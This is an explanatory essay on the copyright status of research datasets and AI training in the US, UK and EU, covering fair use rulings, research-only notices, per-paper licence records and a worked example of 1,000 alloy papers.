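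The claim that company funding makes a dataset's collector commercial is much weaker. Companies pay for a great deal of university research, and nearly all researchers hope somebody will use their results. Researchers also publish datasets so others can check their findings and compare methods on the same material. If a possible commercial user were enough to make the collection commercial, hardly any open dataset would count as research. The Hamburg appeal court took this view of LAION, whose dataset was open to everyone. The answer should be different if the company chose the papers, paid for the copying and received the files before anyone else, because the university would then be working as a contractor. ROSS lost its case even though contractors had prepared its training memos.

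Baio's complaint is stronger as a point about evidence. An author who finds her paper in a public dataset may never learn which companies trained on it. If she sues the university, it can point to its research purpose. A company that has published nothing about its training data may never face a claim.

In Europe the legal basis often fails before a company is involved, because a university that posts the full text of paywalled articles has already gone beyond its research exception. LAION and the Oxford group that made WebVid avoided this problem by publishing links, so each company had to download the material itself. The British research exception that the Oxford group relied on therefore could not cover Meta's downloads.

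### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office examined data laundering, the commercial use of datasets built for research, in its May 2025 report on training. It had asked the public how to treat such datasets. Record companies, publishers and the Copyright Alliance described the practice as a way to avoid liability, and the Alliance added that commercial funding may be evidence of a commercial purpose. An association of intellectual property lawyers replied that the source of funding plays no meaningful role in fair use and that AI does not call for a different rule.

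The Office took a middle position. It treats building a dataset, training on it and distributing the weights as separate acts, often by different organisations, and each act may or may not be commercial. To decide whether a transfer hides a commercial benefit, it would look at the financial relationships between the organisations. A shared funder is therefore relevant, but the Office does not say it is decisive.

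An organisation's legal form doesn't determine whether its use is commercial. A company might train a model to test a new technique, publish a paper and give away the weights, and the Office thinks any commercial gain may be too remote for this to count as commercial use. That changes if the company runs the model in its own paid products or makes large commercial users buy a licence, as Meta's Llama licences do. A nonprofit that licenses a dataset or sells subscriptions to a model is acting commercially, even if its aims are charitable.

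The Office also holds that compiling a dataset is transformative only if someone will use the dataset for a transformative purpose. This is awkward for a university that publishes openly, because it can't know who will download the files. Katherine Lee and her colleagues suggested in their comments to the Office that whether a dataset counts as commercial may depend on people other than its curator. Taken literally, that would let a company's later conduct make a finished research project unlawful. It seems fairer to ask what the university planned and could reasonably expect when it made the copies, and the Office's insistence on identifying each specific use allows that approach.

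For training in general, the Office describes a range:

- Non-commercial research or analysis is likely to be fair if the outputs cannot reproduce portions of the works.
- Training a general language model on a large, varied dataset will often be transformative, which helps a fair use defence without deciding it. The purpose is most different from that of the originals when the developer uses the model for research or a confined task, such as moderating social media posts.
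- Training a music model on recordings so that it can produce new recordings is "at best, modestly transformative", because the results appeal to the same listeners.
- Copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted, competing content is unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available.

A university that extracts melting points from papers is close to the favourable end of this range. A company that uses the university's dataset to build an assistant for writing review articles is somewhere in the middle, and moves towards the unfavourable end if the papers came from a shadow library. It probably does not reach that end, because papers are more factual than novels or songs.

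The Office rejected two popular arguments for training. It rejected the claim that models use works only for "non-expressive" purposes because a language model learns how writers choose and arrange words, which is the essence of expression. It rejected the comparison with human learning because a student may not copy a whole library to study it, and because people remember what they read imperfectly, while training begins with perfect copies. The Office thinks that knowingly using a pirated dataset should weigh against fair use but not decide the case on its own. This matters when a company uses a dataset that someone else built, because the company can hardly claim not to know about pirated material that the dataset's documentation discloses.

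### Status of the report and its use in court

The Copyright Office has apparently still not issued a final version of its report on generative AI training. On its page *Artificial Intelligence Study*, the Office promises one at an unspecified date, "without any substantive changes expected in the analysis or conclusions". In *5 Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Report on Generative AI Training*, the Copyright Alliance expects only an executive summary and tidier formatting, and knows of no earlier report that the Office released in non-final form. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left in place an order that keeps Shira Perlmutter at the head of the Office while she challenges her dismissal. Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, thinks this could lead to formal publication, which would give copyright owners a somewhat more persuasive authority to cite.

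The California judges ruled only weeks after the report appeared, and they divided on several of its main points.

| Question | Copyright Office | Judge Alsup in *Bartz* | Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is training comparable to human learning? | No | Yes, to teaching children to write | No |
| Does a flood of competing works count as market harm? | Yes | No | Yes, with evidence |
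| Do lost fees for training licences count? | Yes, where licensing is feasible | No | No |
| What follows from pirated sources? | They weigh against fair use | Keeping a pirated library was not fair | They may matter, but the authors had no evidence of harm |

The Justice Department has since told Judge Stein the opposite of much of this. The Copyright Office had also considered the concern that licensing would favour the richest developers, and concluded that it did not change the fair use analysis. None of the three main rulings depended on a company's use of a university's research dataset.

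### Labels that say "research use only"

Many academic datasets carry a notice limiting them to research use. Whether the notice binds a company depends on how the company got the files and on what the university owns.

A dataset's non-commercial notice can work as a contract. People must agree to the terms of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs run by researchers at Princeton and Stanford, before they can get the images. They promise to use the database "only for non-commercial research and educational purposes", and anyone who works for a company also accepts the terms on the employer's behalf. An engineer who agrees to this and then uses the images in a product has probably put her employer in breach. If the terms appear only in a text file beside the download, the university has to show that the company knew of them and agreed, which is harder. A company that gets the same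 files from a copy on another website normally hasn't agreed to the terms.

The notice can also work as a copyright licence, but only for what the university owns, which may include annotations, summaries or an original selection of papers. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, and the same reasoning would apply to a university's annotations. It would not apply to the papers, because a university cannot put conditions on rights that belong to the authors or their publishers. In the EU, the university may also have a database right.

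In *AI Data Laundering*, Baio complained that datasets are "frequently relicensed under an open-source license for commercial use". Such a licence frees a company from the university's claims but does not affect the authors' claims.

The authors usually can't enforce a research-only notice because they aren't parties to it. Only the university can, and it has little to gain from suing over files it gives away. The notice may still help the authors if a company reads it and then infringes their copyright, because they can cite it as evidence that the infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum statutory damages in the United States. The notice also helps the university show that it did not intend the commercial use.

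### Selling a model after the research is over

Suppose a university trains a model on battery papers under a research exception and publishes its findings, and a battery manufacturer later offers to buy the model. The exception covered copying the papers. If the model's weights contain no recognisable passages from them, selling the model does not copy the papers, so the sale itself probably needs no permission.

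It is harder to say whether the sale changes the legal status of the training. In Britain, a copy made under section 29A must be solely for non-commercial research. If the university was already negotiating with the manufacturer when it trained the model, the exception never covered the copying. If the offer came as a surprise, the copies served their permitted purpose, and it is hard to see how a later contract could change that. The EU exception also depends on the purpose of the copying, and on whether a company controlled the research body and had privileged access to its results. An American court would consider purpose as part of fair use, and might treat an early sale as a sign of what the university had intended.

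The university should not hand over the papers with the model. A buyer that wants to train the model further on the papers would need its own licence or exception, and so would a company that the professors set up.

Memorised text is a risk even if the research was genuine. Under the Munich court's reasoning, delivering a model that contains memorised passages to the manufacturer would copy those passages again, this time for money, and no research exception covers that. The university could test the model for long verbatim passages before the sale, but the tests might miss some.

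## How dataset builders record permission

A university that sells a model, or a company that trains on a university's dataset, needs to know what permission applied to each paper when it was copied. Dataset builders usually record this in a licence field, which gives the licence of each item. Some fill it in for every paper, while others apply one label to millions of papers.

### The licence of each paper

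The files in arXiv's cloud storage do not include the papers' licences, so dataset builders take them from arXiv's metadata, which they can copy in bulk through OAI-PMH, a protocol for exchanging library records. According to Thorsten, a forum member, one command returns these records in large batches. He posted a short program that prints each computer-science paper's licence. Of the first twenty papers in his output, nineteen had arXiv's default licence and one was in the public domain.

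arXiv's documentation, *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*, explains some traps. Each record describes only the latest version of a paper, although one format also lists the earlier versions. The date stamp on a record is the day arXiv last changed the record, not the day the author submitted the paper. Builders therefore need to note for themselves which version they downloaded and when.

PubMed Central sorts its open-access articles into groups, which *PMC Article Datasets* lists:

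- **Commercial use allowed:** CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC BY-ND.
- **Non-commercial use only:** CC BY-NC, CC BY-NC-SA and CC BY-NC-ND.
- **Other:** a custom licence, no licence tag, or no Creative Commons licence that software can read.

The groups show only whether a licence allows commercial use, so a company still has to follow each licence's other conditions, such as no derivatives (ND).

PubMed Central used to keep commercial and non-commercial articles in separate directories, so a company could download only the commercial ones. In February 2026, the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Changes to PMC Article Dataset Distribution Services Coming in 2026* announced a new service, and PubMed Central deleted the old files in late August. Each version of an article now has a small metadata file that records the licence, according to *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services*. A company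 has to read that file or search with PubMed Central's licence filters.

The search that PubMed Central suggests for commercial reuse includes all manuscripts that authors deposit under a funder's policy, whatever their licence. But the default terms for these manuscripts only make the file available for text mining and for uses "consistent with the principles of fair use". A company can reasonably rely on those terms to mine a manuscript, but they do not clearly let it republish one.

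Archives leave the legal risk with the user. In *Licensing for text and data mining (TDM)*, Stühmer (2026) asked the archive Europe PMC whether he had to check each article in its bulk downloads before mining it. Madhumiethaa Jayaprabha Palanisamy of Europe PMC replied that all the articles were open access and free to mine, but that users were still responsible for complying with copyright.

### One licence for a whole collection

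The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, built S2ORC, a collection of machine-readable papers, by extracting text from PDFs. By July 2020 it held the full text of 12 million papers. The institute first released S2ORC under a non-commercial licence and now uses ODC-By, an attribution licence for databases. The papers keep their own licences, so a CC BY-NC paper in the collection is still CC BY-NC. The institute asks users to check whether the licence permits what they intend to do with "S2ORC and its underlying contents".

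peS2o, which the institute made from S2ORC for training language models, contains about 40 million open-access papers, according to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms. The page for Ai2's *peS2o* on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, also has the single label "odc-by". A company that filters datasets by licence could easily take that label as permission to train on all 40 million.

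Like a university's research-only notice, an ODC-By label covers only what the institute that released the dataset owns. The rights in the text belong to authors and publishers. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that ODC-By by definition does not extend to the individual documents in a collection. Several large web collections, including FineWeb and Dolma, use the same licence.

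A label can also be too strict. The Hugging Face user recursal published a dataset named arXiv-CC0 and tagged it CC BY-SA. If its texts really are CC0, anyone may use them without conditions, and the tag could apply only to something recursal added.

Recording permission separately for each kind of material avoids some of this confusion. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) describes a collection of 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology and lists an Apache software licence for the Anthology's data and CC BY 4.0 for the full texts. The Anthology also hosts other organisations' proceedings, so the CC BY entry may be wrong for a few papers. Semantic Scholar, the institute's literature index, keeps abstracts in a separate file and includes them only "where allowed by licensing", according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023).

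### Keeping only open text

The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte text collection from June 2025, is meant to include only material that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Its makers accepted CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC0 and similar licences, and rejected every licence with an NC or ND condition. They also dropped sources whose licence labels they did not trust, such as OpenAlex, which is known to give inaccurate licence information.

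Most research papers did not pass this filter. The Common Pile's Hugging Face pages list 2.54 million arXiv abstracts, all of which the makers could include because arXiv releases them under CC0, but only about 317,000 full texts, or about one paper in eight. From peS2o they kept 6.3 million papers, roughly one in six if the version they used also contained 40 million.

Filtering by licence is hardest outside the archives that publish licence data. Many websites show their Creative Commons licence as an image, which text-matching software misses. Others give contradictory terms, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". A page may also mention CC BY only because it uses someone else's photograph. Kandpal and colleagues searched web pages for Creative Commons markers, checked the thousand largest domains by hand, and kept 537. For transcripts, they hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels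 that post original CC BY videos and transcribed over 470,000 hours. Choosing channels carefully addresses the problem of false labels, but YouTube also bans unauthorised downloading.

They then trained two language models on the collection, each with 7 billion parameters, or weights. One was trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. The first beat earlier models of the same size with the same amount of training, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on science questions, exam questions and code, and worse on tests of everyday common sense. The second was about level with Llama 2. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests.

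At this scale, leaving out unlicensed text reduces performance on scientific uses only slightly. The loss would probably be greater for a larger model, because the supply of open text is limited. Training the two-trillion-token model already meant repeating some sources up to sixteen times.

Open collections differ in how much licence information they record. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe Common Corpus as made up of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues objected that the collection did not keep full licence information for each document in every source, so users have to trust its makers. Langlais and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, so the criticism may be out of date.

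Even a carefully recorded licence can become outdated. The Common Pile reflects licences as they stood in late 2024, and its makers warn that copyright owners may since have changed theirs. Their cleaning software also removes licence statements from the text as boilerplate, so the separate licence field is then the only place where a user can find the licence.

### Audits of licence labels

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked 1,858 datasets, most of them made to teach language models to follow instructions. For each one, they gathered the licences reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and elsewhere, then looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data itself. A licence for the accompanying code did not count. If a dataset had several licences, they classified it by the strictest.

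In one audit of machine-learning datasets, more than 70 per cent had no licence specified on the popular hosting sites. Of the Hugging Face labels analysed, 66 per cent gave a different category of use from the authors' own licence, often a more permissive one. A company that trusted the labels could therefore have trained commercially on data licensed only for research. The audit reduced the share of datasets without a known licence to about 30 per cent.

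These figures probably understate the problem for anyone working with research papers. The auditors compared labels with what the datasets' makers had declared, and did not establish whether the makers owned the text. Even an accurate copy of S2ORC's label would not show the licence of each paper.

In 2025, LG AI Research, a Korean corporate laboratory, published a larger audit that traced datasets back to the sources they were built from. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, only 605 (21 per cent) still allowed it once the auditors took the sources' terms into account. Most of the problems therefore come from redistribution, and a builder who copies licence labels from the most recent distributor will repeat the errors.

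### Peer reviews given by donation

Builders can also ask the authors. Reviews of submitted papers are a natural case for this, because they are confidential, their writers are usually anonymous, and nobody publishes them under a licence by default. Several earlier collections of reviews came without clear terms. At ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-technology conferences, Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022), in *Yes-Yes-Yes*, tested a process that needs three agreements:

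1. The reviewer agrees to donate all reviews from that round and signs a licence agreement.
2. The editors accept the paper for publication, so that publishing a review cannot leak unpublished results.
3. The paper's authors agree to release the draft and its reviews.

ACL ultimately holds the rights and releases the data under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Reviewers stay anonymous unless they ask for credit, as 37 per cent of those who responded did. The designers wanted a licence rather than simple consent because people can withdraw consent, which would shrink the dataset and make experiments hard to repeat.

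Three rounds in late 2021 produced 11,621 reviews. Reviewers donated 5,656 of them, of which 1,815 concerned accepted papers, and 463, or 4 per cent of the total, passed the last step. Authors were more reluctant than reviewers. They donated about 30 per cent of the accepted drafts, while only 6 per cent of the reviewers who answered refused. The process also skews the data towards accepted papers. Asking for permission does not seem to have added much further bias, because the donated reviews had nearly the same scores as all reviews.

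The reviews went into a collection called NLPeer. The acknowledgements in *NLPeer* (2022) mention a committee's approval, a first attempt at a 2020 conference and a "lively debate" in the field, so the preparation took time. Once set up, the process runs automatically, and *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) reports that it gathers new reviews every two months. Companies get no commercial rights in the reviews, but few datasets of scholarly text have clearer evidence of permission.

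### Collections of conference talks

Datasets that take their talks from the same source can record different permissions. *NUTSHELL* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for training software to write abstracts from speech. *MCIF* (2025) tests whether models can follow instructions about talks in several languages. Both take their talks from the ACL Anthology and rely on its CC BY 4.0 licence. *What Is That Talk About?* (2025) describes a collection of talks with summaries, and instead cites an Anthology notice that allows copies "for the purposes of teaching and research". Unlike CC BY, that notice would not support a commercial model.

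| Dataset | Talks | Recorded permission | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUTSHELL | 6,316 from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, 2017–2022 (1,172 hours) | CC BY 4.0 | Video, audio and abstracts |
| MCIF | ACL 2023, about 10 hours with summaries | CC BY 4.0 | Video files, audio and abstracts |
| ACL 60/60 | 10 from ACL 2022 | ACL's general terms for 2022, CC BY 4.0 | Recordings, transcripts and translations |
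| *What Is That Talk About?* | ACL Anthology, ICML and NeurIPS | Teaching and research notice; written permission for research | Talks paired with summaries |
| LearningPaper24 | 2,287 from ICLR and NeurIPS 2024 | None needed to publish a link | Links to talks, with abstracts and short summaries |

CC BY is the best basis in the table, though it depends on the argument that ACL's terms for its "materials" include videos. It also grants permission to adapt, which builders need in order to publish translations. *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024) describes how people transcribed the ACL 60/60 talks by hand and translated them into ten languages.

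Unusually, the makers of the summary collection obtained written confirmation from ICML and NeurIPS that they could use papers, abstracts and videos for research. This is good evidence of permission, but the conferences could confirm only what they controlled. Authors keep the copyright in their ICML and NeurIPS papers, so the confirmation may be weaker than it looks for a paper without a public licence. It also would not transfer to a company that downloaded the collection.

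*VIBE* (2025) describes LearningPaper24, a dataset that lists the SlidesLive address of each talk instead of distributing the recordings. The makers used an automated browser to check that every video played. They did copy the text of the abstracts. Links also break, so a result that depends on them may be impossible to repeat in five years.

Other datasets combine sources with different terms. The Multimodal Conference Dataset in *Unifying Scientific Communication* (2026) joins arXiv papers, NeurIPS 2023 talks and slides from SlidesLive, and videos from a YouTube channel that explains papers. M3AV, an earlier dataset of academic lectures, draws on five sources. Each source needs its own entry in the permission record, and in the Multimodal Conference Dataset each paper does too. *Paper2Video* (2025) describes 101 papers matched with their authors' recorded talks, including portraits and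 voice samples of the speakers, and refers to the field's "open-sharing culture". That culture does not amount to a licence, and the portraits and voice samples raise separate questions of privacy and publicity.

Dataset builders sometimes release features, which are numbers computed from the sound or images, instead of the recording. This makes sense when the features keep too little information for anyone to reconstruct the talk. But a detailed representation of the sound may be enough to reconstruct the speech, and then it is hard to see why copyright would treat it differently from an audio file.

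### Datasheets, Croissant and removal

A datasheet, a format introduced by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a document in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what people should use it for, and how they distribute and maintain it. Datasheets suit explanations, such as why a builder treated older arXiv papers differently, but prose is impractical for listing a million licences. Mahari and colleagues add that developers who combine hundreds of datasets find it onerous to write such documents by hand. They released a tool that generates a summary, called a Data Provenance Card, from the licence records.

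Croissant is a format for describing datasets to software. MLCommons, an industry and research association, launched it in 2024, and Hugging Face automatically generates Croissant files for many of its datasets. A Croissant file can include the dataset's overall licence and describe each column, including one that holds a licence for every paper. This makes licence records easier to use, but Croissant cannot detect errors in them. If the uploader chose the wrong tag, every program that reads the file will get the wrong licence.

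Builders also need these records when somebody asks for a removal. An author may have posted a paper that was not hers to license, or a publisher may find its articles in the collection. If each item has a stable identifier, such as a DOI or an arXiv number with its version, the builder can find the text, delete it and publish a list of removals. Without one, the builder has to search the text. Removals are harder to apply to copies that others have already downloaded. PubMed Central removes article versions from its cloud storage without notifying anyone, and users can detect this only by comparing the current inventory with an older one. A builder who has downloaded articles from there should therefore repeat the comparison before each new release of the dataset.

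Removing a paper from a trained model is harder still, because it usually requires expensive retraining. Even with donated data, removal can be a problem. Dycke and colleagues acknowledge that their donation process has no formal way to withdraw reviews from datasets that others have derived from theirs. Dataset builders can at least explain these limits to contributors before they agree.

### The EU's public summary

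The EU's AI Act requires model providers to summarize their training data using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers first give general information about themselves, the model and the kinds of data, such as text or images. They then identify the sources, grouped into public datasets, licensed or otherwise private datasets, material scraped from the web, users' data and synthetic data. Finally, they explain how they respected rights reservations and removed illegal content.

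The provider must name the large public datasets it used. For scraped material, it must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer. It does not have to list individual works. The Commission chose this level of detail to balance the interests of rights holders against trade secrets.

Suppose the alloy paper's author reads in a summary that a company trained on peS2o. She can check whether peS2o includes her paper only because the dataset is public and identifies its papers. If the company had used a private collection, she would learn little from the summary, which might list arXiv among the scraped domains without identifying the papers taken. The summary therefore narrows the evidence gap that Baio complained about, but authors still need the dataset builder's records to find out whether a company used their papers.

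### An example with 1,000 papers

Suppose a group wants to build a small collection on alloys in December 2026. It has found 1,000 papers, 900 of them on arXiv. Of those 900, 250 are under CC BY, 100 are under non-commercial Creative Commons licences and 550 are under arXiv's default licence. The other 100 papers are subscription articles. The group also wants all 1,000 abstracts, plus 100 recorded talks, of which 40 are under CC BY and 60 have no public licence.

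The example makes several assumptions. Everyone in it subscribes to the journals, under contracts that do not mention mining. The publisher has reserved its rights under EU law for both articles and abstracts, and nobody has reserved rights in the arXiv papers or the talks. The talks are ordinary files on the conference's website, so nobody has to bypass technical protection. The people who applied the licences had the right to do so.

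On licences alone, the position is as follows.

| Material | Collect | Use in research | Use commercially | Redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 CC BY papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with credit |
| 100 non-commercial papers | For non-commercial purposes | If non-commercial | No | Non-commercially, with credit |
| 550 papers under arXiv's default licence | No | No | No | No |
| 100 subscription articles | No | No | No | No |
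| 900 arXiv abstracts (CC0) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 100 abstracts of subscription articles | No | No | No | No |
| 40 CC BY talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with credit |
| 60 other talks | No | No | No | No |

"No" means that the licence gives no permission to copy the item into a dataset. People may still read the 550 papers on arXiv. A non-commercial project can use 350 papers and a company can use 250, and both can use 900 abstracts and 40 talks. If some of the 100 non-commercial papers also have an ND condition, the group may share those only in unadapted form.

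Exceptions change these numbers a great deal and make them depend on who is copying and where. The next table shows how much each builder may copy to extract facts such as melting points.

| Builder | Papers | Abstracts | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| German university, for research | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| German company | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| British university, non-commercial | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
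| British company | 250 | 1,000 | 40 |
| American university | 1,000 if the use is fair | 1,000 if the use is fair | 100 if the use is fair |
| American company | 250, and the rest if the use is fair | 900, and the rest if the use is fair | 40, and the rest if the use is fair |

The German company cannot use the 100 subscription articles or their abstracts because the publisher has reserved its rights. It can use the 100 non-commercial papers because it relies on the mining exception and does not need the licence. The British company has no mining exception, but section 60 of the British act generally lets it copy the abstracts of journal articles.

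The American university has a strong case for fair use when it extracts facts and publishes only the results. The American company also has a good case if it sells the facts, but a more doubtful one if it sells a tool that competes with the publisher's. If the German and British universities and the German company trained a language model instead, they would also face the open question of whether their exceptions cover training.

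None of this allows anyone to publish more of the collection. Whichever country it is in, the group may publicly release the 250 CC BY papers, 900 abstracts and 40 talks. It may add the 100 non-commercial papers only if the release is non-commercial. For everything else, it can publish titles, authors, identifiers and links, along with the melting points it extracted.

A licence field with a single entry cannot hold all this, because an exception is not a licence. If the German university wrote "research use permitted" beside the 550 default-licence papers, a later user might think that the authors had agreed. It is better to keep the licence apart from the builder's own reason for copying. One of the 550 papers might have this record:

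| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | arXiv number, version 2 |
| Licence | arXiv default licence |
| Source of the licence | Licence page for version 2 |
| Downloaded | 7 December 2026, in Germany |
| Rights reservation | None found on that date |
| Basis for this copy | German research exception, section 60d |
| May we publish the text? | No |

If a German company later asks for the collection, the university can filter on these fields. It can hand over the 250 CC BY papers, the 900 arXiv abstracts and the 40 CC BY talks as files. It can send identifiers for the other 650 arXiv papers, which the company can download itself under the general mining exception after checking again for reservations. The company will have to ask the publisher for the 100 subscription articles.
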